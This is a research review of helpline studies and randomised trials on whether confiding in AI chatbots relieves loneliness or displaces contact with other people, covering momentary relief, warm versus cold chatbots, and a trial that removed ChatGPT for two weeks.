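In 1953 Chad Varah, a London vicar, started Samaritans for people who were thinking of suicide. He planned to counsel them himself while volunteers kept them company in the waiting room. But many people who had talked to a volunteer no longer needed to see him, and within months he left the listening to the volunteers. In the United States, the federal government set up a national network of local crisis centres in 2001. It became the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline in 2005, and since 2022 callers have reached it by dialling 988. Just before that change, the network answered over 100,000 calls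 a month (National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, 2022).

Many calls to general helplines are about things people might also tell a friend. *Mental health concerns during the COVID-19 pandemic as revealed by helpline calls* (Brülhart, Klotzbücher and colleagues, 2021) draws on records of conversation topics from 12 helplines. Before the pandemic, 37% of calls were about relationships, 20% about loneliness and 13% about fears and anxieties.

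Helpline workers learn to build rapport quickly and to respond without judging. Some lines give advice, while others mostly listen. Most lines are meant to give one-off or short-term help in a crisis, as Pirkis, Middleton and colleagues (2016) explain in *Frequent callers to telephone helplines*. Workers may also refer callers to a particular service, including one they already use. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 adults who had been suicidal when they rang the American line in 2020 or 2021. About 73% remembered agreeing a plan for staying safe after the call, and 49% remembered a referral to mental health care.

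### Gateway or terminal

A gateway service leads people to further help, and a terminal service replaces that help. Which one a service is depends on what people would have done without it. If a man rings a helpline, feels better and never sees a doctor, the line was terminal for him only if he would otherwise have seen one.

Callers do seem to feel better. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1* (2007), by John Kalafat, Madelyn Gould and colleagues, assessed 1,617 people in crisis at the beginning and end of their calls to eight American centres. Their distress and hopelessness fell during the call and kept falling over the next few weeks. In the companion study of 1,085 suicidal callers, *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007), suicidal feelings also eased during the call, but 43% of those reached again had had suicidal thoughts since. In the 2025 study, 98%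 of callers said the call had helped, and 41% had had suicidal thoughts again.

These studies had no comparison group, so some callers might have felt better just as soon without ringing. The 2025 sample probably also over-represents calls that went well, because counsellors asked for permission at the end of the call and left out anyone who needed emergency services. Longer-term evidence is no stronger. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, found 17 studies of later outcomes, only one of them a randomised trial.

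The best evidence on whether helplines lead callers to other help comes from *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Munfakh and colleagues, 2012), which reports interviews with 654 callers about two weeks after a counsellor had referred them elsewhere. About two-thirds of those referred back to a current or former mental health provider had gone, compared with only 16% of those referred to a new one. Including people who found a comparable service themselves, just over half of callers with a mental health referral had used such a service since the call. However, about three-quarters of these people were already in treatment when they rang. Among callers who were not in treatment, 26% had used a service since the call, compared with 77% of those who were.

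So the line mainly kept people in care they already had, and it was not very effective at getting people into new care. Two weeks is a short time to find a therapist, though, and nobody knows how many of the 26% would have found one without calling.

The reasons people gave for not seeking further help don't show whether the call had replaced it. More than half gave a reason related to the problem itself, such as that it would get better, that they could handle it alone, or that they no longer felt they needed help. Some may have stopped feeling they needed help because the call had relieved them, which would mean the helpline ended their search for help. Others may have held the same view of their problems for years. About a third mentioned money, and nearly as many mentioned distrust of mental health services or stigma.

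In the 2025 study, callers who received a referral were not detectably more or less likely to find the call helpful or to have suicidal thoughts again. Callers who felt that the counsellor had listened and cared tended to do better on both measures. Counsellors may have referred the people in most trouble, which would hide a benefit of referral. Even so, the conversation appears to matter more to callers than the referral, as Varah also found in his waiting room.

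### Frequent callers

For a few people, a helpline is a regular confidant. Pirkis and colleagues analysed 411,725 calls to Lifeline, Australia's largest helpline, from late 2011 to mid-2013. They defined frequent callers as people who rang at a rate of about 20 calls a month for at least a week. These people were 3% of callers but made 60% of the calls. They averaged about 95 calls each, while everyone else averaged fewer than two.

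The researchers also surveyed 69 frequent callers at two centres. While 39% said they had rung because of an immediate crisis, 86% said they regularly rang to let Lifeline know how they were feeling, and 59% had nobody else to talk to. In longer interviews with 19 of them, some described calling as a habit they couldn't resist, some wanted support with constant troubles, and others rang when something upset them.

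Frequent callers seem more likely to have had nobody to begin with than to have let the helpline replace everyone else, since they tended to live alone and to have serious mental and physical health problems. They also saw doctors, psychologists and psychiatrists, so the line had not replaced professional care. But Pirkis and colleagues concluded that the service encouraged frequent calling by allowing unlimited anonymous calls to whoever answered. They proposed offering frequent callers a dedicated, specially trained listener and set times to ring. Earlier trials of limiting calls or assigning one worker had shown some promise in reducing how much people rang.

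Helplines have struggled with frequent callers for over 50 years, partly because their capacity is limited. Lifeline could answer only 83% of its crisis calls in 2014, and a person who rings every evening takes up a line that someone else needs. Chatbot users don't compete for a line, so no one is under pressure to ask why someone talks to a chatbot 20 times a month, and that person may simply look like a satisfied customer.

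If confiding in AI is as concentrated among a few people as calls to Lifeline are, an average over all users will also be misleading. A trial could find no effect on the typical person's friendships and miss a large effect on the few who account for most of the conversations.

### When friends were out of reach

In early 2020, lockdowns made it much harder for people to see their friends, which was roughly the opposite of an experiment that takes a technology away. Brülhart and colleagues collected data on 8 million calls to 23 helplines in 19 countries. Calls peaked six weeks after the outbreak, at 35% above their earlier level. The share of calls about loneliness rose by 1.5 percentage points. If the share was also that much higher at the peak, there were then about 45% more calls about loneliness than before.

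Helplines got more calls during the pandemic, when confiding in friends was harder, but this may not mean that people were using helplines as a substitute for friends, because the pandemic also gave them more to worry about. Calls about fear, including fear of infection, rose more than calls about loneliness. The American suicide line, however, was no busier in the first wave than a year earlier.

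Calls had fallen to roughly 6% above normal by about the eleventh week, although they rose again with later waves. The records don't follow individuals, but most people who turned to a stranger when they were cut off evidently did not keep calling at the same rate. This pattern suggests that people can use a substitute for a while and then go back to each other. It is less certain that they would return as readily from a chatbot, because helplines are often busy and the next listener usually knows nothing about the caller, while a chatbot may remember months of conversations.

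### Calls to lonely people

Some services ring lonely people, an approach often called telephone befriending. Kahlon, Aksan and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Layperson-Delivered, Empathy-Focused Program of Telephone Calls on Loneliness*, tested it on 240 clients of a Texas charity that delivers meals. Half received calls for four weeks from 16 young people, mostly undergraduates, with an hour's training. The callers were told mainly to ask about whatever the other person brought up. They called on five days in the first week, and after that people chose to receive two to five calls a week. Most kept all five. The other half received no calls.

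Loneliness on the three-question UCLA scale, which runs from 3 to 9, fell from 6.5 to 5.2 among those who received calls and from 6.5 to 6.3 among those who did not, a difference of 0.48 SD. Depression and anxiety also improved. The improvement on a second loneliness scale was smaller and could have been due to chance. The UCLA questions are mostly about how people feel, while the second scale is more about how they judge their relationships.

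Within a month, the calls made people feel less lonely but did not detectably change their social networks, which the researchers measured separately. By the definitions used here, the calls were an addition. *Reducing Loneliness and Social Isolation Through the HELPeN Telephone-Call Program*, a Spanish trial in which nursing students rang older people, found less loneliness and more perceived support, though participants may have been counting the student as part of that support.

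### What families do when paid help arrives

Economists have studied a similar question in the care of older people, namely whether informal care (unpaid help, mostly from family) replaces formal care (professional or paid help) or adds to it. Van Houtven and Norton's *Informal care and health care use of older adults* (2004) found that help from adult children reduced home health care use and delayed moves into nursing homes, so the two kinds of care were substitutes.

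Whether one kind of help replaces another depends on the task. Bolin, Lindgren and Lundborg (2006), in *Informal and Formal Care Among Single-Living Elderly in Europe*, studied 3,559 people over 50 who lived without a partner. Frail people tend to get more of every kind of help, which can make any two kinds look like complements. To avoid this problem, Bolin's team used differences in family help that came from factors such as how many children a person had and whether the eldest lived far away. Family help reduced the use of paid help at home but increased visits to doctors and hospitals. A daughter who does her father's shopping reduces his need for a home help, but she may also notice that he is short of breath and make him a doctor's appointment.

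Studies of the reverse effect, that of paid care on family care, are closer to the question about AI. *Informal and Formal Care in Europe* (2007) found that an extra €1,000 of government spending on care made middle-aged women 6 percentage points less likely to care for someone outside their own household. *Does the amount of formal care affect informal care?* (Perdrix and Roquebert, 2021) found only a small reduction in France. In the United States, *Formal long-term care expansions and their ripple effects on family care* (2026) found that when states expanded publicly funded home care, the chance that adults gave family care rose by 5 points, mostly through errands, but the increase disappeared within two to three years. Whether paid care appears to add to family care can therefore depend on how long after an expansion it is measured.

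By analogy, a chatbot could replace a friend's listening and still lead to more of what it can't provide, for example by suggesting a visit to the doctor. The analogy is limited because none of these studies measured how much families talk while they do the shopping, or whether paid help reduced those conversations.

### AI in place of a helpline

Recent British surveys suggest that many people have used AI instead of human support. In BACP's *Young people turning to AI as loneliness takes toll on mental health*, a 2026 survey by a professional body for counsellors, 46% of people aged 16 to 24 had used AI instead of turning to a person about their mental health. About 31% had used it instead of talking to a friend, and 20% instead of a therapist. Because these figures count anyone who had ever done so, they give little information about the diversion ratio.

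The charity Mind (2026) asked people why they had used a chatbot instead of formal support such as a doctor or counselling. More said they preferred AI (31%) than said they couldn't get formal support (18%), which weakens the argument that AI mainly serves people with no alternative. In Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, 20% of those who had used chatbots for mental health support said it had helped them avoid a potential crisis. If some of them were right, a few calls to helplines may have been avoided.

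None of these figures is about helplines specifically. Falling call volumes would be the obvious sign that AI is replacing helplines, but American totals are hard to interpret because the 988 number arrived only months before ChatGPT and increased demand. Another sign would be that calls became more serious on average, as people took their milder troubles to chatbots. *Loneliness and emotional support helpline use in Spain*, a study of 20 years of contacts with one service, reports that the share involving suicidal crises was highest in the most recent years. But its researchers were not studying chatbots, and they warn that changes in need, publicity or record-keeping could explain this.

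The helpline charity Samaritans is wary of AI. Its *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing* (2026) warns that simulated intimacy may deepen loneliness, delay people telling someone and displace human relationships. Samaritans wants emotionally responsive companions kept away from minors, and would limit adults' use of chatbots that simulate relationships to practising particular skills. It offers a rival service, so it is not impartial, but it also reports that people with experience of suicidal feelings told it chatbots are easier to open up to and "better than nothing" at night. Samaritans' *Using AI for emotional support* (2026) suggests using AI to prepare what to say to a professional or someone trusted, which would make AI a gateway to human support.

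### Endings, money and the listener

Helpline research finds that a short conversation can bring relief, but few callers go on to get new professional help, even when someone trained suggests it. This probably applies to chatbot users too. Nix (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* that chatbots often fail to refer people in distress to help.

However, a helpline worker ends the call, and the caller may then call a relative, whereas a chatbot will usually continue for as long as the user types. Helplines also gain nothing from a longer call, which takes up a volunteer's time and keeps another caller waiting. A chatbot company has more mixed incentives. A long conversation raises its computing costs, but a subscriber who comes back every night is less likely to cancel, and a company that sells advertising earns more from people who stay longer.

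The experiment by Ho, Hancock and Miner suggests that callers may not need to know a person is there to feel relief. But the listener also matters because a volunteer who answers at four in the morning gives up sleep, as a friend might, for someone they have never met. For a caller who has come to believe that nobody would bother, that may matter more than anything the volunteer says.

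## Experiments comparing AI with a person, another activity or nothing

Few helpline studies had a comparison group, but chatbots are easier to test. Since 2023, several teams have randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot or do something else. Their results look contradictory. In one trial a chatbot eased loneliness about as well as a person did, and in another it did no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal.

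Most of the disagreement comes from what the comparison group did and when the researchers asked people how lonely they felt. Momentary relief is a drop in loneliness from just before a conversation to just after it, while lasting change is a difference in how lonely someone is on an ordinary day weeks later. A chatbot could provide momentary relief every evening for a month without making any lasting change.

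### One conversation, several comparisons

The best-known evidence that a chatbot can briefly relieve loneliness comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and three colleagues. In April 2023 they recruited 601 people online and gave each of them one activity for 15 minutes. Some typed to a friendly chatbot called Jessie, which ran on a version of GPT-3, and another group did the same but believed Jessie was a person. Others typed to another participant, used YouTube as they liked, or sat alone without any device. Everyone rated their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale.

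| Fifteen minutes of | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |
| YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Typing to a person | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Typing to a chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Typing to a chatbot they took for a person | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness by nearly 12 points relative to doing nothing, which made people lonelier. It reduced loneliness by fewer than 4 points relative to YouTube and had no advantage over a person.

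These results have several weaknesses. The groups had only 32 to 58 members, because the team excluded about half the sample for failing comprehension questions. One of those questions was confusing, though the results held up when the team included those people. In the 2024 working paper, the team compared each group with its own starting point, and the drop after YouTube narrowly missed significance, so the evidence that a chatbot works better than videos is thin. The group that believed Jessie was a person is also unusual, because only 37% of the people the researchers tried to deceive believed them, and the researchers dropped the rest.

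The "person" in this test was another paid online worker, and no participant talked to a friend. So the result supports a narrow claim that 15 minutes with a chatbot relieves loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with a stranger who is also paid to take part.

### Compared with nothing

In April 2024 the same team ran a week-long version with a newer model, GPT-4, which remembered earlier chats. One group talked to Jessie for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after each chat. The other group only rated their loneliness once a day, which took about 90 seconds. By the end, 314 people remained in the chatbot group and 362 in the comparison group. Loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points (0.20 SD) during a chat, and people who had just chatted were about 5.5 points less lonely than the comparison group.

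These ratings also allow a rough check on whether the relief added up. If each chat lowers loneliness by *d* points, and a fraction *r* of that relief survives until the next day, the gap between the groups after the chat on day *n* is

$$d\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{\,n-1})$$

Very little of the relief seems to have lasted until the next day. If half of it had lasted overnight, a gap of 5 points on the first day would have grown to about 10 by the seventh. If none had, the gap would have stayed at 5. The actual gap was 4.2 points on both the second and fifth days, and it did not grow significantly over the week. This comparison would miss some carry-over if later chats helped less than earlier ones. The drop on the first day was the largest, but the drops on the other six days were similar to each other.

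Loneliness also fell over the week in the comparison group, at least as fast as in the chatbot group. The researchers suspected that participants may have found it caring to be asked each day how they felt. Without a comparison group, the researchers might have credited the chatbot with the decline among its users. They wrote in the working paper that an AI companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week", but in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2026, they more carefully describe "momentary reductions in loneliness after use".

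One trial did find a change that lasted beyond the conversation. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges either to use a well-being app called Flourish for six weeks or to continue as usual. Both groups grew less lonely over the term, as new students tend to, but the students with the app did so slightly faster. Their sense of belonging at their college also rose, while the other group's stayed much the same. Both effects were very small, with standardised estimates of 0.03 for loneliness and 0.04 for belonging. Depression, anxiety and stress did not detectably change.

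Unlike a companion, the app's chatbot, Sunnie, talks briefly with students about how they feel and then suggests something to do, such as paying someone a compliment, having a meaningful conversation or going for a walk. If a student reports good news, Sunnie may encourage them to share it with others. The researchers estimate that students used the app for only 5 to 20 minutes a week and suspect that the gains came from what students then did with other people.

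That is plausible, but the trial could not test it, because no group used an ordinary chatbot without the suggestions. When students described the app in their own words, 22% credited the chatbot with helping them and only 8% credited the activities. The result is also fragile, because the paper reports eleven comparisons of this kind and none would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing so many. Students who knew they had a new app may have expected to feel better. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third, De Freitas, advises it and owns shares in it.

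### Compared with another activity

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton University gave their comparison group a daily activity, because any benefit over doing nothing could come from having a pleasant routine rather than from the chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, they asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly at any point in loneliness, a broader measure of social health, or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

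But with about 78 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 SD or more, roughly the effect that a month of friendly phone calls had on older people in Texas. The trial makes it unlikely that three weeks of Replika helps as much as those calls did, but it could easily have missed a gain or loss of 0.2 SD.

One difference was that, after one week and again after two, the Replika group agreed more strongly that they wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now". After the first week, the averages were 1.95 for the Replika group and 1.46 for the comparison group on a scale from 1 to 5. The difference was gone by the third week. According to the signal argument, a chatbot reduces the drive to seek out other people, so Replika users should have wanted company less. The result is only mild evidence against that argument, because the questions didn't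 specify human company and nobody checked whether the participants went on to see more people.

The trial also gives reason to doubt people's own reports of how an app has affected their relationships. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had helped their relationships, but their scores on an 18-question scale of social health had not changed more than anyone else's. Word-game players who saw their game as more humanlike also reported larger effects on their relationships, though Wordle is unlikely to have caused them. Surveys that ask users whether a companion app has helped or harmed their friendships probably have some of the same bias.

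Four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game players who answered a follow-up survey had kept playing, while 22% of the Replika users, who had not chosen the app themselves, had kept chatting.

### Compared with a person

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (2026), Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many have left old friends behind and not yet made new ones. For two weeks, some students texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day. Others texted Sam, a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to listen, show care and validate feelings. The rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day.

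Only the students who texted each other became significantly less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student and about 2% among those who used the chatbot, Sam, or kept a journal. Someone who began at 40 on the UCLA scale would end at about 36 after texting a student and about 39 after using Sam or the journal. Sam improved students' mood more than the journal did, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, but did not significantly reduce their loneliness.

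Neither effort nor a lack of warmth seems to explain the difference. Students sent eight to ten messages a day in both chats, and Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the researchers found more empathy in Sam's messages than in the human partners' messages.

Some features of the trial favoured the human partners. The paired students met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, and a third of them swapped contact details at the end, so some may have gained a friend. The students were also not very lonely at the start and lived among thousands of potential friends. Li's team warned that the results may not apply to more isolated people, such as some older adults.

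The trials give rough values for the earlier example of the hundred conversations. In that example, AI did good overall as long as the diversion ratio was lower than the benefit of talking to AI divided by the benefit of talking to a person. In the 15-minute test, the benefit compared with doing nothing was 11.7 points for the chatbot and 12.0 for a person. That fraction is about 97%, so almost every chatbot conversation could replace one with a person before chatbots did net harm. In Li's trial, the benefit compared with keeping a journal was zero for Sam and about 7 percentage points for a fellow student. That fraction is zero, so by this measure any chatbot conversation that replaces one with a person is a loss.

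Both fractions are rough, and the people involved were strangers, not friends. But whether the comparison covers one evening or two weeks changes the answer more than any plausible improvement in the chatbot would.

Few lonely students have a researcher to find them a texting partner, however. Freeland Fisher points out in *The human advantage we're not leveraging* that people make better companions than bots only if someone asks them to take part. For a student who would otherwise have texted nobody, journaling is the fairer comparison. Compared with journaling, Sam leaves loneliness unchanged but improves the evening. The trial supports universities pairing up new students more than it supports taking their chatbots away.

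### Compared with another chatbot

Some trials compare only different kinds of chatbot, to find out which features matter. In a one-off test of 1,381 people, De Freitas and colleagues compared Jessie, a friendly chatbot, with a formal assistant that offered no emotional responses and a bot that could only do grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Fifteen minutes with Jessie lowered loneliness by 8.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the assistant, while the limited bot had no significant effect. People felt far more "heard" by Jessie, and feeling heard explained more of Jessie's advantage than how competent it seemed. A chatbot's manner therefore matters a good deal for momentary relief.

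*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger and longer trial, run at the MIT Media Lab with researchers from OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some used text, some used a neutral voice mode, and some used an engaging voice mode with more expressive replies. Within each of these groups, a third discussed a set personal topic each day, such as what they were grateful for, a third discussed a set impersonal topic, and a third talked about whatever they liked. All nine resulting groups used AI.

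The differences between the randomly assigned groups were tiny. People who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely than those who typed, and people who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own. The estimates were all between 0.03 and 0.04 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4. These estimates hold constant the time people spent with the chatbot, but the assignment itself changed that time. People given the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and those who typed averaged 4.4. Holding time constant removes any effect a voice has by keeping people talking, and can make the groups less alike than random assignment had made them.

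Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. This was the trial's most widely reported finding, but it did not come from random assignment. Participants chose how long to talk, and the analysis adjusted for how lonely they were at the start but not for events during the month, such as a break-up, that could have increased both their loneliness and their use of ChatGPT. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged under 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours. The shift in preferences towards AI that Shi and colleagues found came from the same trial.

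### Turning the warmth up and down

Kirk and colleagues wanted to vary a chatbot's relationship-seeking, meaning behaviour that invites a bond, such as jokes, claims to have feelings and signs of being invested in the user. Users can undo written instructions that tell a chatbot to be warm or cold. When simulated users asked chatbots to behave more like a close friend, or more like a tool, those following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

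To vary the model's warmth, Kirk's team first used other AI models to write thousands of example conversations, each with a warm reply and a cold one. From these they trained a steering vector, a set of numbers that makes warm replies more likely when added to the model's internal calculations and cold replies more likely when subtracted. Adding or subtracting all of it, half of it or none produced five levels of warmth. Simulated users could barely change the warmth of a model steered this way. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 2,028 participants a level of warmth and a topic, either their emotional lives or British politics.

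In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. Mood improved more after talking to a warm version, but that benefit also shrank over the month. The moderately warm version was the most popular, and the warmest put people off.

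Participants grew more attached to the AI even as it appealed to them less. Each week, they rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. Those with warm versions rated their sadness about 6 points higher than those with cold ones, and sadness rose over the month in every group, most of all in the final week. Meanwhile, people felt increasingly less understood. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. About one participant in four came to miss the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimated that there was one more such person for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one.

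A month with a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on social health compared with a month with a cold one. The researchers measured social health by combining a loneliness scale with a scale of social ties, which includes a question about how many relatives and friends a person can talk to about private matters. The difference was 0.04 SD, with a plausible range from −0.02 to 0.10. That range is narrow enough to rule out all but a small effect in either direction, which the Replika trial could not do. The comparison can't rule out an effect that warm and cold chatbots share.

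The topic mattered slightly more than the warmth. People who discussed their emotional lives ended the month with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 SD). Compared with people in a separate study who had a single conversation at the start of the month, those who discussed their emotional lives were no better or worse off, and those who discussed politics were a little better off. This comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies. Still, it does not support the idea that talking daily about one's feelings with a general-purpose model improves emotional health over time.

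### Why the relief does not last

Part of the relief probably comes from novelty, since the appeal of Kirk's warm chatbots faded over time. But novelty can't explain why a chat on the fifth day still helped De Freitas's participants, yet little of that benefit remained on the sixth. Li told 404 Media that "making people feel momentarily happy is not that hard". Loneliness over months depends more on who is in someone's life than on what improves a single evening.

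The questions also affect the results. Guingrich and Graziano used a version of the UCLA scale in which people rate how often they feel "I find myself waiting for people to call or write" and "I am no longer close to anyone". A good conversation with Replika may make these statements feel less true for half an hour, but the person may still get no calls the next day. Someone content with an AI's company might keep giving the same answers, so the scale may understate what the chatbot does for them. These are still the right kind of questions for finding out whether a chatbot has brought anyone closer to other people.

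The trials may also have recruited the wrong people, since most participants hadn't chosen to use a companion and many were not especially lonely. A few minutes of use a day may also be too little. Regular use of Replika reduced loneliness in a trial of 120 severely lonely college students, according to PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*. Those students had more room to improve, but they also followed a detailed plan that included psychological assessments and help with their studies, so the chatbot's company may not have caused the improvement. AI could instead make people who already rely on it lonelier, since Zhao and colleagues found that users became slightly less lonely after two weeks without it.

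Li's explanation is that with a chatbot, "you never have the chance to give something back." The students in her experiment expressed far less empathy to Sam than to their human partners, who had troubles of their own. Two lonely students can help each other, and being useful makes people feel that they matter.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because Li's team did not randomly assign who could give support. The phone calls to older people in Texas don't fit it easily. The callers were there to listen, and the older people became less lonely even though they mostly received attention. Perhaps they felt that they were giving something too, by talking to a student who wanted to hear about their lives. Or perhaps it mattered that a person had chosen to call. Researchers could test these possibilities by pairing new students again and telling one of each pair mainly to listen and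 the other mainly to talk. If giving support is what chatbot conversations lack, the listeners should end up less lonely than the talkers. If a person's attention is enough, the talkers should do at least as well, and a chatbot that asked its users for help would still leave them as lonely as before.

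## Contact with other people over months, and when AI is taken away

Most of the trials above lasted between fifteen minutes and six weeks, and they mainly measured how people felt. To find out whether AI reduces people's contact with each other, some researchers have followed chatbot users for months. Others have randomly assigned people to talk to AI, or to give it up, and then asked how much they saw other people.

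### A year with chatbots

Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months (*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, 2026). Of the 2,149 participants, 979 answered all four surveys (Hedrih, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2026). In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents had used a chatbot socially in the previous four months, for example for company or advice on a life decision.

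Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. When their use rose, they tended to feel more isolated four months after that. Emotional isolation and chatbot use may therefore increase each other. But Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, less connected people again went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not predict a loss of connection.

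In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that feelings of isolation shift easily, while social connection is part of a person's more stable self-image and takes longer to change. The result from the single question may also be due to chance, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. Break-ups probably don't account for both lower connection and more chatbot use, because people who had been through one felt less connected four months later but did not use chatbots more. Neither measure counts conversations, and a person can feel more isolated while talking to friends as often as before.

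A shorter panel study, *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, had mixed results. Students who felt more supported by chatbots in the second of three surveys were less lonely in the third. But feeling supported by AI also predicted more anxiety about social situations, which in turn predicted more loneliness. The researchers tried a stricter model that separates lasting differences between students from changes within each student, but the software could not reach a solution. The study therefore can't rule out that shy students simply value chatbots more and find each term harder.

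*Living with AI Companions* comes closer to the question because its researchers asked Character.AI users how much time they spent with other people in person. They surveyed 1,182 adult users and, about a year later, 439 of them again. They scored how intensively people used the chatbots, how far they treated them as companions and how readily they confided in them. On each score, someone 1 SD above average reported about 0.15 SD less time with other people. Someone who spent 1 SD less time with others also had well-being about 0.15 SD lower. Multiplying the two gives a loss in well-being of about 0.02 SD, roughly as small as the gain Valkenburg and Peter estimated for teenagers' instant messaging.

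These figures cannot show that chatbot use came before the lack of contact with people, because only the second survey asked about time with people. A woman who knew nobody when she started using Character.AI, and still knows nobody, would give much the same answers as one who started with plenty of friends and gradually dropped them for the chatbot. The researchers adjusted for age, gender, relationship status and time on the app, but this could not distinguish the two cases.

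The timing doesn't suggest a slow erosion of friendships either. Once the researchers controlled for current use, chatbot use at the first survey had no direct link with well-being a year later. In simulations that gave more weight to earlier use, the link with well-being weakened. These results are easier to explain if the link reflects something happening at the time, whether chatbots keep people at home or people turn to chatbots during bad months.

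The panel also lost 63% of its members, mostly because they had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. Heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for these differences but could not correct for differences they had not measured. Of those who returned, 108 had stopped using the chatbots. It would be useful to know whether they saw more of their friends after stopping, but the researchers had not asked about their social lives at the start.

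Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, avoided dropout by studying existing Reddit posts. They compared what 1,984 Replika users wrote in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They matched these users with people who posted about Alexa or Google Assistant and with ordinary Reddit users. Using software trained to recognise expressions of loneliness and suicidal thoughts, they found that both rose more among the Replika users than in either comparison group. Use of words the researchers class as "interpersonal focus" also rose, but this may not show a turn towards other people, because someone writing fondly about a Replika would use many of the same words.

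Matching makes the groups alike in how they wrote beforehand, but it can't rule out that a bereavement or a divorce led someone both to download Replika and to write sadder posts. The date of a first forum post is also a poor guide to when somebody started using the app. Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 15 users of companion apps and found both effects on human contact. One man, whose conversations with a friend kept fizzling out, practised on a fictional character who resembled her. Other users reached out to people less because they feared ridicule for having an AI companion.

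### Assigned to talk to a chatbot

An experiment in France avoids the problem of telling cause from effect. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a working paper on 12,365 adults. For 28 days, half of them had personal conversations with AI chatbots while the other half went about their lives as usual. The chatbot users enjoyed the conversations, but by the end of the month they were lonelier, less satisfied with life, ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family than the comparison group.

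This is the most direct evidence so far that confiding in AI can displace contact with other people. Louis Fréget, one of the three researchers, suspects that some conversations "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination" and leave people less inclined to go out or call someone. If he is right, the harm comes from going over one's troubles every day, and keeping a diary about them might do the same. The trial can't rule this out because the comparison group had no daily task.

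With about 6,000 people in each group, the study could detect differences of around 0.05 standard deviations, so a clear result may still be small. The researchers assigned the conversations, so the result may not hold for people who choose to have them. By contrast, a 2026 trial of sycophantic AI by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues found no change in time spent with others.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

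Zhao and colleagues instead took AI away. Zhao told Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, that the effect of using AI for mundane tasks "was still not settled". Between May and July 2026 her team recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. For 84% of them, productivity was the most frequent use. Only 3.2% of their past conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

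The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. The one-day break made it harder for the comparison group to guess the study's purpose and gave them a reason to stay in it. Everyone installed a browser extension, which blocked 36 AI sites and checked their ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Participants answered short daily surveys about how many people they had dealt with and how long they had socialised.

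The table shows how the two-week group's answers changed relative to the one-day group's.

| Outcome | Difference (SD) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| In-person interactions, main surveys | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social interactions, daily surveys | +0.15 | Yes |
| Time spent socialising, daily surveys | +0.13 | No |
| Satisfaction with social life | +0.14 | No |
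| Time spent working | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness, two weeks after the break | −0.16 | Yes |

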